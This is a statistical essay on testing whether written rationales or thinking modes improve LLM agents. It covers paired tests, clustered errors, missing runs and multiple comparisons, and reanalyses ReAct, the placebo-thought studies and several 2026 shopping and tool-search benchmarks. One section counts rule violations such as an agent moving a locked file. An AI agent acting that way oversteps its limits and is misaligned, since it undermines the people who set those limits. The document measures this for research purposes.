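$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = p_1^2 + p_0^2 - 2p_1p_0 = (p_1-p_0)^2$$

This holds for each task, so it also holds for the averages over all tasks. The extra disagreement between conditions equals the mean squared effect of the rationale.

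In the worked example, the conditions disagree on 70 of 300 tasks, or 23.3%. Suppose the experimenter repeats both conditions, and repeats of the same condition disagree on 18% of tasks on average. The excess is 0.053, so the root-mean-square effect on a task is √0.053, or about 23 percentage points, although the mean effect is only 6.7. If the rationale had raised every task's chance by exactly 6.7 points, the excess would have been 0.067², or less than half a percentage point.

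Squaring removes the sign, so the formula does not show which tasks gained. The figures would fit an agent that gains 23 points on 64% of tasks and loses 23 points on the other 36%. They would fit equally well if the agent gained 80 points on 25 of the 300 tasks and the other 275 were unaffected. The rationale harms performance on about a third of the tasks in the first case and on none in the second. The experimenter would have to run individual tasks many times to tell the two cases apart.

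Wang derives a closely related correction to estimate the variance of the effects across tasks. This variance is the mean squared effect minus the square of the mean effect, which in the example is 0.053 − 0.004 = 0.049, a standard deviation of 22 points. Wang finds that the correction matters most with few runs per question, because chance then makes the effects look more varied than they are. The same subtraction can separate the variation in actions between different rationales from the variation in actions after the same rationale.

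The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent once the task is fixed. If the two repeats in a condition reuse a seed or a cached reply, they may be near copies. Disagreement within the condition is then too low, and the estimated effect of the rationale includes differences due to chance. If a slow server makes the same tasks time out in both conditions, the conditions agree too often and the estimate is too small. Using fresh seeds helps with the first problem, and randomizing the order of tasks and conditions helps with the second.

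The estimate is also noisy. With one pair of runs per task, the 23.3% alone has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is nearly half the 5.3-point excess. An experimenter who reports a typical effect should give an interval for it.

### More tasks or more repeats

Repeats also make the mean difference more precise, up to a limit. With $K$ runs per task in each condition, Miller's formulas give

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}{K}\right)}$$

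Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true effects across tasks, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the average variances between repeats in the two conditions. In the worked example, $\omega^2$ is 0.049, and $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2$ equals the 18% disagreement between repeats, because the sum and the disagreement rate both equal the average of $p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)$.

| Runs per task in each condition | Standard error with 300 tasks |
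|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.3 points |

The last row is not zero because a different set of 300 tasks would have given a different average effect.

Miller also gives a formula for planning. To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% level, the number of tasks must be at least

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}{K}\right)$$

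For a true effect of 6.7 points and one run per condition, this comes to about 400 tasks. The experiment with 300 tasks had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. With five runs per condition, 150 tasks would be enough, but that takes 750 pairs of runs instead of 400. Adding tasks is therefore more efficient than repeating runs when more tasks are available. Many benchmarks have a fixed number of tasks, however, so repeating runs is the only option.

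Bjarnason and colleagues recommend about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, given the median noise in their data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a preprint on coding agents, approximates the number of runs as 16 times the variance between runs divided by the square of the gap to be detected, which gives the same figures. These counts cover only the noise from rerunning the same 500 issues, so they suit the claim that a rationale helps on those issues. A claim about software issues in general must also allow for the choice of issues, and Wang criticises published intervals that leave this out.

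Repeated runs of a task do not count as extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks with three repeats each. The correct analysis averages the repeats within each task, which leaves five paired differences. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five pairs. Treating the 15 runs as 15 separate pairs would have lowered the threshold to 2.145.

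Averaging a task's repeats first can give a score between 0 and 1, so McNemar's test does not apply directly. *Lost in the Request* resamples the per-task differences instead. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) keeps McNemar's test by counting a task as solved only if the agent solved it in every repeat. This changes what the test measures, since a rationale could raise the average success rate without getting any task solved in every repeat.

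Sometimes the scores in a run shift together. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a preprint on agents that test hypotheses, reports three runs of one model over the same 200 cases, with mean scores ranging from 0.245 to 0.636. If the cases varied independently, with scores between 0 and 1, the average of 200 would have a standard error of at most 0.035. Something must have affected many cases together, so a test that treats them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. The preprint therefore adds a second test that compares only the run averages. With three runs on each side of the comparison, this test has little power, so a null result is weak evidence of no difference.

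### Decisions from the same episode

Fixed-history experiments usually take several decisions from one episode. The 400 decisions that Mouseli and Moayedi saved for Qwen3.5-9B came from only 90 episodes. If an early command left one episode in a confusing state, all its later decisions may go wrong together, and they provide less information than the same number of decisions from separate episodes. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Let $d_{ic}$ be the difference between conditions on decision $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar d$ the average difference and $n$ the number of decisions. Miller's clustered standard error can be written as

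$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i (d_{ic}-\bar d)\right)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another and those in opposite directions cancel. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error for a model's score that was three times the ordinary one.

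The episode bootstrap handles the same problem without a formula. From 90 episodes, a program draws 90 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the effect from all the decisions in the drawn episodes, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the process between 2,000 and 10,000 times. For a rate such as errors per attempt, they recomputed total errors and total attempts each time, because the number of attempts also varies.

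"Rationale-augmented agents" uses a sign-flip test for its p-values. The test adds up the differences within each episode, then calculates how often random signs on these sums would give a total at least as large in either direction. In one comparison, Qwen3.5-9B moved a locked file at 9 of 104 saved decisions without reasoning and at none with it. An exact McNemar test on nine independent pairs, all in the same direction, would give p = 0.004. The sign-flip test gave 0.031, or 2/64, which is the value for six episodes that all point the same way, so some episodes evidently supplied more than one of the nine errors.

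The sign-flip test and the bootstrap interval can disagree when there are few errors. In the same comparison, Qwen3-8B made four such moves without reasoning and none with it, over 68 episodes. The sign-flip p-value was 0.13, which is consistent with the four moves falling in four separate episodes (2/16 = 0.125). A bootstrap resample would leave out all four episodes only about 1.6% of the time, so the 95% interval for the difference would start above zero. Mouseli and Moayedi note that such disagreements occur and use the intervals as their main summary. With a count as small as four, the sign-flip result seems safer to rely on.

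### Missing pairs

If one run of a pair is lost, the other cannot contribute to a paired difference. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested agents that plan chemistry experiments to work out how a reaction proceeds. They compared a standard prompt with one that spelled out four reasoning steps, so both conditions had a rationale. For each of nine models, they planned to compare 120 pairs of reasoning traces, or 1,080 in total. Two traces from DeepSeek V3.2 could not be retrieved from storage, so they dropped the two matching traces and compared the remaining 1,078 pairs.

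This kind of loss does little harm, because it is small and a storage fault probably has nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning. Other losses in the same study were larger. One analysis needed the fifth and last experiment that each agent proposed, but for DeepSeek that experiment was recorded under both prompts for only 145 of 200 reaction systems. As when truncated replies are discarded, the remaining 145 may be easier than the full set. Kuroki and colleagues say that the incomplete histories limit what they can conclude.

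Dropping pairs can also shift the estimate. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell 4.9 points, from 42.5% under the standard prompt to 37.6% under the longer one. On the 197 systems with valid results under both prompts, it fell 4.1 points.

An experimenter can check how much missing runs could matter by assuming first that they all failed, then that they all succeeded. Suppose the worked example had started with 315 tasks, and 15 runs with a rationale crashed. Without a rationale, the agent succeeded on 9 of these tasks and failed on 6. If all 15 lost runs are counted as failures, the agent solved 45 tasks only with a rationale and 34 only without one, a difference of 3.5 percentage points that chance could easily explain. If all 15 are counted as successes, the difference is 8.3 points. Losing fewer than 5% of the runs in one condition can therefore put the conclusion in doubt. When a rationale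 causes the crash, for instance by using up the token limit, the run should be counted as a failure of that condition.

### Many comparisons, and plans made in advance

A researcher who tests a rationale on 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which it affects, has a 64% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05. Holm's method controls this by comparing the smallest of $m$ p-values with 0.05/$m$, the next smallest with 0.05/($m$ − 1) and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. *SciLENS* (2026), a preprint on agents that gather scientific evidence, applies this method across six benchmarks. If the p-value of 0.017 in the 300-task example had been the smallest of six, it would have been above the first threshold of 0.0083.

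Many studies report intervals that are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so readers have to allow for this themselves. Kuroki and colleagues give 18 such intervals for changes in how their nine models explored the possible experiments. Seven exclude zero, compared with about one expected by chance alone. Some of these seven changes are very likely real, but any one of them could be a false positive.

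Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if readers know how many comparisons there were. An experimenter who removes a rationale also has to decide how to treat truncated runs, which score to use and when to stop adding repeats. Each choice lets the experimenter pick, often unconsciously, the version with the clearer effect. Experimenters can pre-register these choices by publishing a dated plan before the runs begin. A more modest step is to label which comparisons were planned and which were exploratory, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* does. The paper also shows every pairwise contrast where its researchers chose a comparison after seeing the data.

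*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026 preprint) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For rationales, this would mean comparing two runs of the "with" condition. If the analysis reports an effect there, something is wrong with the analysis. In a small comparison of this kind, Mouseli and Moayedi evaluated the same 400 decisions twice under one condition with greedy decoding. They counted 21 rule violations the first time and 18 the second, and warn against reading a difference of that size as an effect.

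The method behind that preprint also sets equivalence bounds in advance. These are the limits within which a difference is too small to matter, and any claim that a rationale makes no difference requires them. If the 70 discordant pairs in the worked example had split evenly, the estimated effect would be zero, but the interval would still run from −5.5 to 5.5 points. Showing that the effect lies within 3 points of zero would take about 1,000 tasks, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

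## ReAct against acting alone, and the placebo test

The first influential comparison of agents with and without rationales was *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). It gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, an extra kind of action for writing rationales, which the paper calls thoughts. Earlier thoughts stayed in the context. The model learned the format from worked examples in its prompt, which a person had made by carrying out each task and typing in thoughts along the way.

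The action-only baseline, Act, used the same examples as ReAct with the thoughts deleted. The researchers compared the two on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia articles, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. In both, the agent could search for an article, look up a phrase in it or give its answer. The other two benchmarks were ALFWorld, the household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products.

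| Benchmark | Measure | Act | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers that match exactly | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | Accuracy | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld | Success with the best of six prompts | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | Success | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The differences on the two Wikipedia benchmarks are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. ReAct scored 29.4% instead of 27.4% on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, so changing the questions can move its score by more than the 1.7 points that separate it from Act. The WebShop difference is better supported, since even an unpaired 95% confidence interval from its 500 shopping requests runs from about 4 to 16 points.

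For each of ALFWorld's six task types, Yao and colleagues annotated three examples and made six prompts, each from a different ordered pair of examples. ReAct beat Act with all six prompts, by 33% to 90% in relative terms and 62% on average. ReAct's average success rate was 57%, which implies roughly 35% for Act.

Act, the agent without thoughts, seems to have depended more than ReAct on getting the right examples. No single prompt got Act above 45% overall, but its best scores on the six task types average 64%, so different types must have done best with different prompts. ReAct's best scores average 75%, against 71% overall. Choosing the best prompt separately for each type would therefore shrink the gap between the two agents from 26 points to about 11. Some of that reduction is luck, since each type has only about 22 tasks and the best of six noisy scores will be too high.

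### What the action-only examples lost

Act and ReAct used the same model, tasks and example commands, but only the ReAct examples included a person's advice. In ALFWorld, this advice broke the goal into steps and listed likely places for an object, such as cabinets and countertops for a spray bottle. One HotpotQA example asks whether *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture* is a documentary about Finnish rock groups. In the Act version, the agent finds that the first film is about an American politician, then answers with the second without looking it up. The model has to infer that the agent chose the second film by elimination.

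The gap between Act and ReAct therefore combines the effect of writing thoughts during the task with the effect of reading better examples. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the annotated examples in both prompts and using prefilling to stop one agent from writing thoughts.

Yao and colleagues ran a partial control for content. They rewrote the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples to cover only the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out where objects are likely to be and when a subgoal is complete. With its best prompt, this agent succeeded on 53% of tasks, compared with 71% for standard ReAct and 45% for Act. Including thoughts was evidently not enough to get the full benefit. Here too, though, the examples changed along with the agent's own thoughts.

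ReAct also describes a failed ALFWorld run in which a person edited the agent's thoughts. The person removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. The edits clearly changed its actions, but the hints also gave it human help.

The advantage of ReAct over Act also depended on the model. When the researchers prompted two smaller PaLM models on HotpotQA, ReAct did worst of the four methods they tried, which included Act. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, it did best. With ReAct prompts, GPT-3 succeeded on 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks. *ReAct Prompting*, the page for the researchers' code, also reports a WebShop score of 35.8%. Neither source reports an Act score for GPT-3, so these runs show that the format worked with another model, but not that the thoughts were responsible.

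### Replacing the thoughts with a placebo

Two years later, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested what the thoughts contributed in ALFWorld. They kept the two-example format and rewrote the examples in six ways:

- They gathered all the thoughts into one plan at the start.
- They did the same but replaced specific names with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location".
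- They replaced every thought with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."
- They reversed the order of the statements within the thoughts.
- They removed the guidance and inserted two invalid commands, each followed by the simulator's reply that nothing happens.
- They added a thought after each of those failures to explain it.

The table gives success rates in percent.

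| Thoughts in the examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One plan at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| One anonymous plan at the start | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
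| *Number of tasks* | *134* | *134* | *60* | *60* |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving of thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains how well ReAct works. The evidence on interleaving is fairly good for the GPT models, all of which did better when the examples in the prompt had a single plan at the start. But an agent given those examples still writes a plan before it acts, and the plan stays in its context. The result is therefore evidence about where to put the rationale, but doesn't show whether the agent needs one.

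The evidence on content is weaker. The paper does not give the paired outcomes, but the success rates and task counts are enough to calculate unpaired intervals. Changing to the placebo raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate by 2 points (95% interval −9 to 13), lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's by 4 points (−16 to 8), and raised GPT-4's by 13 points (−3 to 30). These results are compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of 9 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 16 for GPT-3.5-Instruct. Claude Opus lost 27 points (−44 to −10). Only this last change is hard to explain by chance, and it goes against the conclusion.

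The researchers changed the thoughts in the examples but left the agent free to write its own. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that the models copied the pattern of the examples. An agent given placebo examples therefore probably wrote the placebo phrase itself, but a count of how often it did so would have made the test much stronger. Any useful thoughts it wrote instead would have contaminated the placebo condition. The "failures" example printed in the 2024 paper contains no thoughts at all, so that condition is closer to Act than to ReAct with different content.

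### A thought can matter by doing harm

The 2025 version adds the Act baseline, so readers can compare agents with no thoughts, placebo thoughts and ordinary thoughts. It also adds a newer GPT-4 model, GPT-4-0613.

| Model | Act | Placebo | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 30% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 41% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0% | 36.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 30% | 56.6% |

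GPT-4-0613 solved 42 of 60 tasks without thoughts and 16 with them. Bhambri and colleagues take this as further evidence that ReAct prompting is futile. The result counts against using these prompts with that model, but a drop of 43 percentage points also shows that adding thoughts greatly changed what the agent did. Most of the drop also appeared with the placebo, which suggests that the thinking steps caused trouble whatever they contained. Claude Opus did worse with the placebo than without thoughts, but better with ordinary thoughts, as one would expect if their content mattered.

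The paper gives an example where the content of the thoughts seems to have misled an agent. Asked to put a pencil on a shelf, the standard ReAct agent wrote that one shelf already had a mug on it and that it should look for an empty shelf, though the task did not require one. It continued this way until it failed. The agent succeeded when it had a single plan at the start instead.

Two problems make the study's numbers less certain. The standard ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct is 44.7% in the 2024 version and 50.7% in the 2025 version, while the scores for the six variations are the same in both. With the newer figure, that model scores about 10 points lower with the placebo than with standard ReAct, rather than 4. Every published confidence interval also has the width expected for 100 tasks, which is too narrow for the models that attempted 60.

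The researchers also changed the prompt for the Claude models, which solved nothing with the original one. They added an instruction to give one action at a time and no extra information. With the same addition, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1%. GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld task under every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands and the program could not read them, so its score is not evidence about reasoning.

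The new WebShop results do little to settle the matter, since no model exceeded 8% in any condition and a placebo could hardly have lowered the scores. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the scores were low because they chose shopping requests at random, so the examples no longer resembled the tasks. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 varied requests, and both PaLM and GPT-3 succeeded on more than a third of them.

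### The dispute over worked examples

Verma and colleagues attribute ReAct's success to the model imitating examples that closely resemble the task. Standard ReAct prompts give an agent two examples of the type of task it will attempt. When both examples came from another task type, success rates fell to between 0% and 6.6% for all four models. Replacing only one example cut GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate from 44.7% to 17.9% but made little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude Opus. In a further test, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to put two objects somewhere. It succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 52% when the examples matched the task.

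This is the largest and most consistent effect in the study, but part of it may come from the agent not knowing the right commands. The prompt doesn't list the valid commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. For heating tasks, the mismatched examples only showed an agent moving objects. An agent given those examples could reason well and still not know how to phrase the command to heat something.

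Another test replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, and GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 27.6% to 1.6%. Verma and colleagues present this as brittleness to trivial changes, but in the prompt printed in their appendix, the replacement also altered letters inside other words. "Open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato", so the example contains a command that the simulator would reject. Claude Opus fell only from 56.6% to 50%, and GPT-3.5-Instruct did slightly better than before.

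Even if the models rely heavily on similar examples, their thoughts may still matter, because an agent may need both. Testing this would require varying the similarity of the examples with and without thoughts, then checking whether the benefit of thoughts changes. Neither version of the study reports results for Act with mismatched examples.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have found that ReAct beats acting alone on the same benchmark. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, ran four models on the 134 ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4o, which had scored zero for Bhambri and colleagues, succeeded on 76.1% without thoughts and 85.1% with them. GPT-4o-mini gained 9.7 points, and two Llama 3.1 models gained 7.5 and 27.6. Only the 27.6-point gain is clearly larger than chance on its own, but all four models improved. Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival to ReAct, so they had no obvious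 reason to make it look good. Even GPT-4o solved some tasks only without thoughts.

Their own method asks the agent to describe its current state in relation to the goal, rather than to plan the next action. This raised GPT-4o to 93.3% and the smaller Llama model from 29.1% to 60.5%, so the kind of thought made a considerable difference, although the examples again changed along with the instruction. They also tested the content of thoughts more directly by giving the smaller Llama model different thoughts at one point in a task to heat an apple, with the history fixed. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while two misleading ones made bad actions more likely. This test covered only one decision, and the researchers chose the thoughts, but the examples stayed the same.

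The benefit varies with the environment. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, *SkillGen* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 actions per task and did not count thoughts against that limit. The model's success rate was 43.4% with thoughts and 40.2% without. *MetaAct* (2026), a preprint, compared standard ReAct with the method of Kim and colleagues on 60 ScienceWorld tasks. Each solved three, but the newer method earned somewhat more partial credit (31.9 against 27.5).

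### From worked examples to thinking modes

Many current agents no longer learn to write thoughts from examples. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a preprint, describes an ALFWorld agent whose prompt tells it to think and then act. The program lists the available actions at every turn, so the agent need not learn the commands from examples. *DeReAct* (2026), another preprint, uses one ReAct instruction for both general research questions and software repairs. An experimenter can remove such an instruction without also removing a person's advice about the task, such as where to find a spray bottle.

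A model with a thinking mode can reason without being told to, so removing the thought from a ReAct prompt does not necessarily remove the reasoning. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) compared prompts with and without the thought on ordinary models and on models trained to reason. On tasks that involve planning subgoals and keeping track of the situation, ordinary models did significantly worse without the thought, while reasoning models often held steady or improved slightly. The reasoning models may not have needed the extra text because they had already reasoned elsewhere.

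For these models, experimenters also have to switch off the thinking mode in the action-only condition. For the placebo test, they can replace the agent's own rationale with filler just before the action, instead of rewriting examples and hoping that the agent copies them.

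## Task success with and without thinking in current agents

Studies of current agents usually compare the same agent with its thinking mode on and off. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an August preprint from the Chinese retailer JD.com, did this with 11 agents on 291 shopping tasks. Each agent had the same tools and limits in both conditions, with up to 16 steps and 16,384 tokens of output per turn.

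In a task, the agent must choose several products that work together, such as a phone and accessories that fit it, or a meal for a group. It can search a frozen catalog of more than four million products and use a calculator. It also has a budget and five or six coupons, and it must find the permitted combination of coupons that gives the lowest price for the basket it chooses. In the preprint's example, the products cost 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120 yuan, which leaves 130. Another takes 10% off what remains, which leaves 117, and delivery brings the total to 122. About 70% of the coupons belong to groups from which the agent may use only one, so it has to calculate and compare several such totals.

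To succeed at a task, an agent must pass four tests. The products it picks must meet every requirement in the request, about 11 on average. It must choose the best legal coupons and keep the final price within budget, which together count as one test, the rule checks. Its reply must meet five standards of presentation, and the prices it reports must be complete and correct. A program carries out the rule checks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the rest.

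The table gives pass rates in percent, with thinking on first and off second.

| Agent | Overall success | Rule checks | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2 / 14.4 | 83.8 / 28.5 | 92.4 / 93.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.9 / 30.2 | 80.8 / 57.0 | 83.2 / 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 / 35.7 | 82.8 / 70.4 | 93.8 / 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.8 / 11.3 | 73.9 / 75.9 | 92.1 / 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5 / 21.3 | 73.5 / 57.0 | 96.6 / 70.1 |
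| Kimi K2.6 | 44.0 / 14.1 | 67.4 / 35.7 | 92.8 / 75.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 / 4.1 | 63.6 / 48.8 | 89.3 / 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.8 / 23.4 | 65.6 / 65.3 | 59.8 / 68.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 25.4 / 6.2 | 54.0 / 31.3 | 72.5 / 44.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 17.5 / 3.1 | 46.4 / 9.6 | 81.8 / 88.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 / 12.4 | 20.3 / 49.1 | 78.4 / 51.2 |

Ten agents did better with thinking, and the median change was a gain of 22.7 points. Agents also failed some tasks with thinking that they had solved without it. GPT-5.5 solved 178 tasks only with thinking and 42 only without it, a net gain of 136. Qwen3.6-27B solved 15 only with thinking and 36 only without it, a net loss of 21.

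Qwen's loss is unlikely to be chance. It solved 36 tasks without thinking and 15 with it. If it solved none of the same tasks both times, the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.005, and any overlap would make p smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6's net gain of 13 tasks would be significant only if no more than 43 tasks changed outcome, counting both gains and losses.

Reruns alone might produce a count nearly as high as 43. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated unchanged runs of coding agents on 45 hard software issues and found that a median of 13% of the issues changed outcome. At that rate, 38 of 291 shopping tasks would change. Shopping agents may be more or less variable than coding agents, but Li and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition, so their counts of recovered and lost tasks include some that would have changed anyway.

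The table also doesn't show which models need thinking most, because "off" may remove more reasoning from one model than from another. Li and colleagues describe each provider's two settings as the closest available counterparts.

### How the definition of success changes the result

Claude Opus 4.6's overall success fell by 38.5 points without thinking, and nearly all of the loss was in presentation. It passed the rule checks on six more tasks without thinking than with it. Its product choices and price reports barely changed. The pass rate for meeting the request was 77.7% with thinking and 76.6% without, and the pass rate for reporting prices was 94.5% with thinking and 94.8% without.

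The pass rates are enough to show how much this one test matters. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 failed 23.4% of tasks on the request, 24.1% on the rules and 5.2% on prices. Even if no task failed more than one of these tests, the share that passed all three would be

$$1 - 0.234 - 0.241 - 0.052 = 47.3\%$$

This is a minimum, since some tasks probably failed two of the tests. If the three tests were independent, the share would be about 55% without thinking and 54% with it. Opus 4.6 was probably about as good at shopping without thinking as with it, but its published score without thinking is 11.3%.

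To meet the presentation standards, a reply must open with a summary, explain how the items fit together, list costs readably, link product tags clearly to the text, and use clean prose without leftovers from the search. One possible cause of the drop is leakage, where the agent works through its options in the visible reply. Such a reply could fail for not opening with a summary or for mentioning rejected products. Replies from Opus 4.6 were longer without thinking (1,547 characters on average, against 1,246), and those from DeepSeek V4 Pro grew even more. But Li and colleagues did not test for leakage, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 presented their answers slightly better without thinking.

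A breakdown by standard would help, as would a stronger way of suppressing the reasoning. *ComboShoppingBench* turns thinking off using only the providers' switches. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a preprint on models that keep reasoning when told not to, compares the switch alone with two levels of instruction against explaining and with a prefilled answer. If Opus 4.6's presentation scores recovered under the stricter instructions, leakage would be the likely cause of the drop.

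The presentation scores also depend on the judge. Li and colleagues checked it against human labels on 30 replies, all from Qwen3.6-27B without thinking. On presentation, it agreed with the human labels in 94.7% of 150 decisions and caught 74% of the failures. Errors of that size could easily account for the smaller differences in the presentation column, but not for the drop of 72 points, unless the judge scores replies in Opus 4.6's style quite differently.

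GPT-5.5's overall success fell even more than Opus 4.6's, but for a different reason. Its presentation was unaffected, while its rate of finding the best coupons fell from 94.2% to 39.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on both presentation and rules. A shop that displays orders in its own template might therefore be able to run Opus 4.6 without thinking and see little drop in performance, while GPT-5.5 would often miss the best coupons for its customers.

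Qwen3.6-27B had the opposite pattern. Thinking raised its presentation score by 27 points and lowered its rule-check score by 29. People asked which reply they preferred might well have favoured the thinking mode if they didn't check the sums.

### When thinking lowers success

With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B made 1.19 calculator calls per task, compared with 4.21 with thinking off. It found the best coupons on 27.1% of tasks instead of 64.3% and reported correct prices on 61.5% instead of 81.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its own reasoning for sums that it should have given to the calculator.

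This explanation is a plausible guess, but the other agents give some reason to doubt it. Calculator use fell with thinking in ten of the 11 agents, and nine of those ten did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 7.04 calls to 1.92 and gained 14.5 points. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro almost stopped using the calculator (0.15 calls) and found the best coupons on 56.0% of tasks, up from 15.5%. Fewer calls can't be harmful in general, so the explanation holds only if Qwen is also worse than the others at arithmetic without a calculator.

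Removing the calculator in both conditions could test whether Qwen does worse with thinking because thinking replaces calculator use. If that is the cause, the disadvantage should disappear. Truncation seems a less likely cause, because Qwen's final replies were about as long with thinking as without, and 95.9% of them named valid coupons.

The same model also did worse with thinking in *ToolSearcher*, a September 2026 preprint. Its tasks come from StableToolBench, a set of 765 requests that each need one or more tools from a library of about 16,000. The model searches the library several times and then lists the tools it would use. F1 here combines the share of the model's chosen tools that are correct with the share of the correct tools that the model chose.

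| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Exact list, off | Exact list, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 | 18.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 | 24.7% | 12.6% |

*ToolSearcher* gives no error bars. In an unpaired calculation for exact lists, the interval for Qwen3.6-27B's loss is roughly 8 to 16 points, while the intervals for the other two models include zero. The effect is in the same direction for all three models, but they come from one family, so the results are weak evidence about thinking in other models.

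A third preprint, *SyntaxBench* (2026), suggests that part of the problem is specific to Qwen3.6-27B. The preprint tests models on character-level text operations, without an agent. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with thinking off. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with thinking on and off on four tasks where it was already close to the maximum. Either Qwen3.6-27B reasons poorly for its size, or its commonly used settings do not suit its thinking mode. None of the three preprints shows which explanation is correct.

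*ToolSearcher* proposes that thinking expands the request and leads the search away from the functions the user needs, but it did not test this explanation on the general-purpose models. It did compare its own trained models with versions that learned to write a plan before each search. Planning lowered F1 from 0.513 to 0.462 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.531 to 0.496 on Qwen3-4B, although the share of exact lists on Qwen3-4B rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.1%.

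The plans often only paraphrased the request. The preprint attributes this to training that rewarded finding and choosing the right tools but did not separately reward a good plan. That explanation is also untested, though a training run with such a reward could test it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, rationales helped throughout training, so training for a task does not always make them useless.

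### The think tool

In March 2025, Anthropic published results for a "think" tool, which Claude can call during a task to write down a thought. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, points out that the tool itself does nothing, so any benefit must come from the text the model writes or from the instructions that come with it.

Anthropic tested a "think" tool, which gives the model a place to write out its reasoning between actions, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow a company's policy. The success rate on airline tasks rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the agent had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason, such as listing the rules that apply to a request and checking whether any information is missing. The rate was 40.4% with the tool alone and 41.2% with only the built-in thinking mode.

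Most of the 20-point gain appeared only with the added prompt. The post reports no test of the same guidance without the tool. A list of rules to check might also help an agent that acts directly, and if so, part of the gain does not come from writing thoughts. The post gives the baseline as 37.0% in the text and 33.2% in a table, so the tool alone added either 3 or 7 points.

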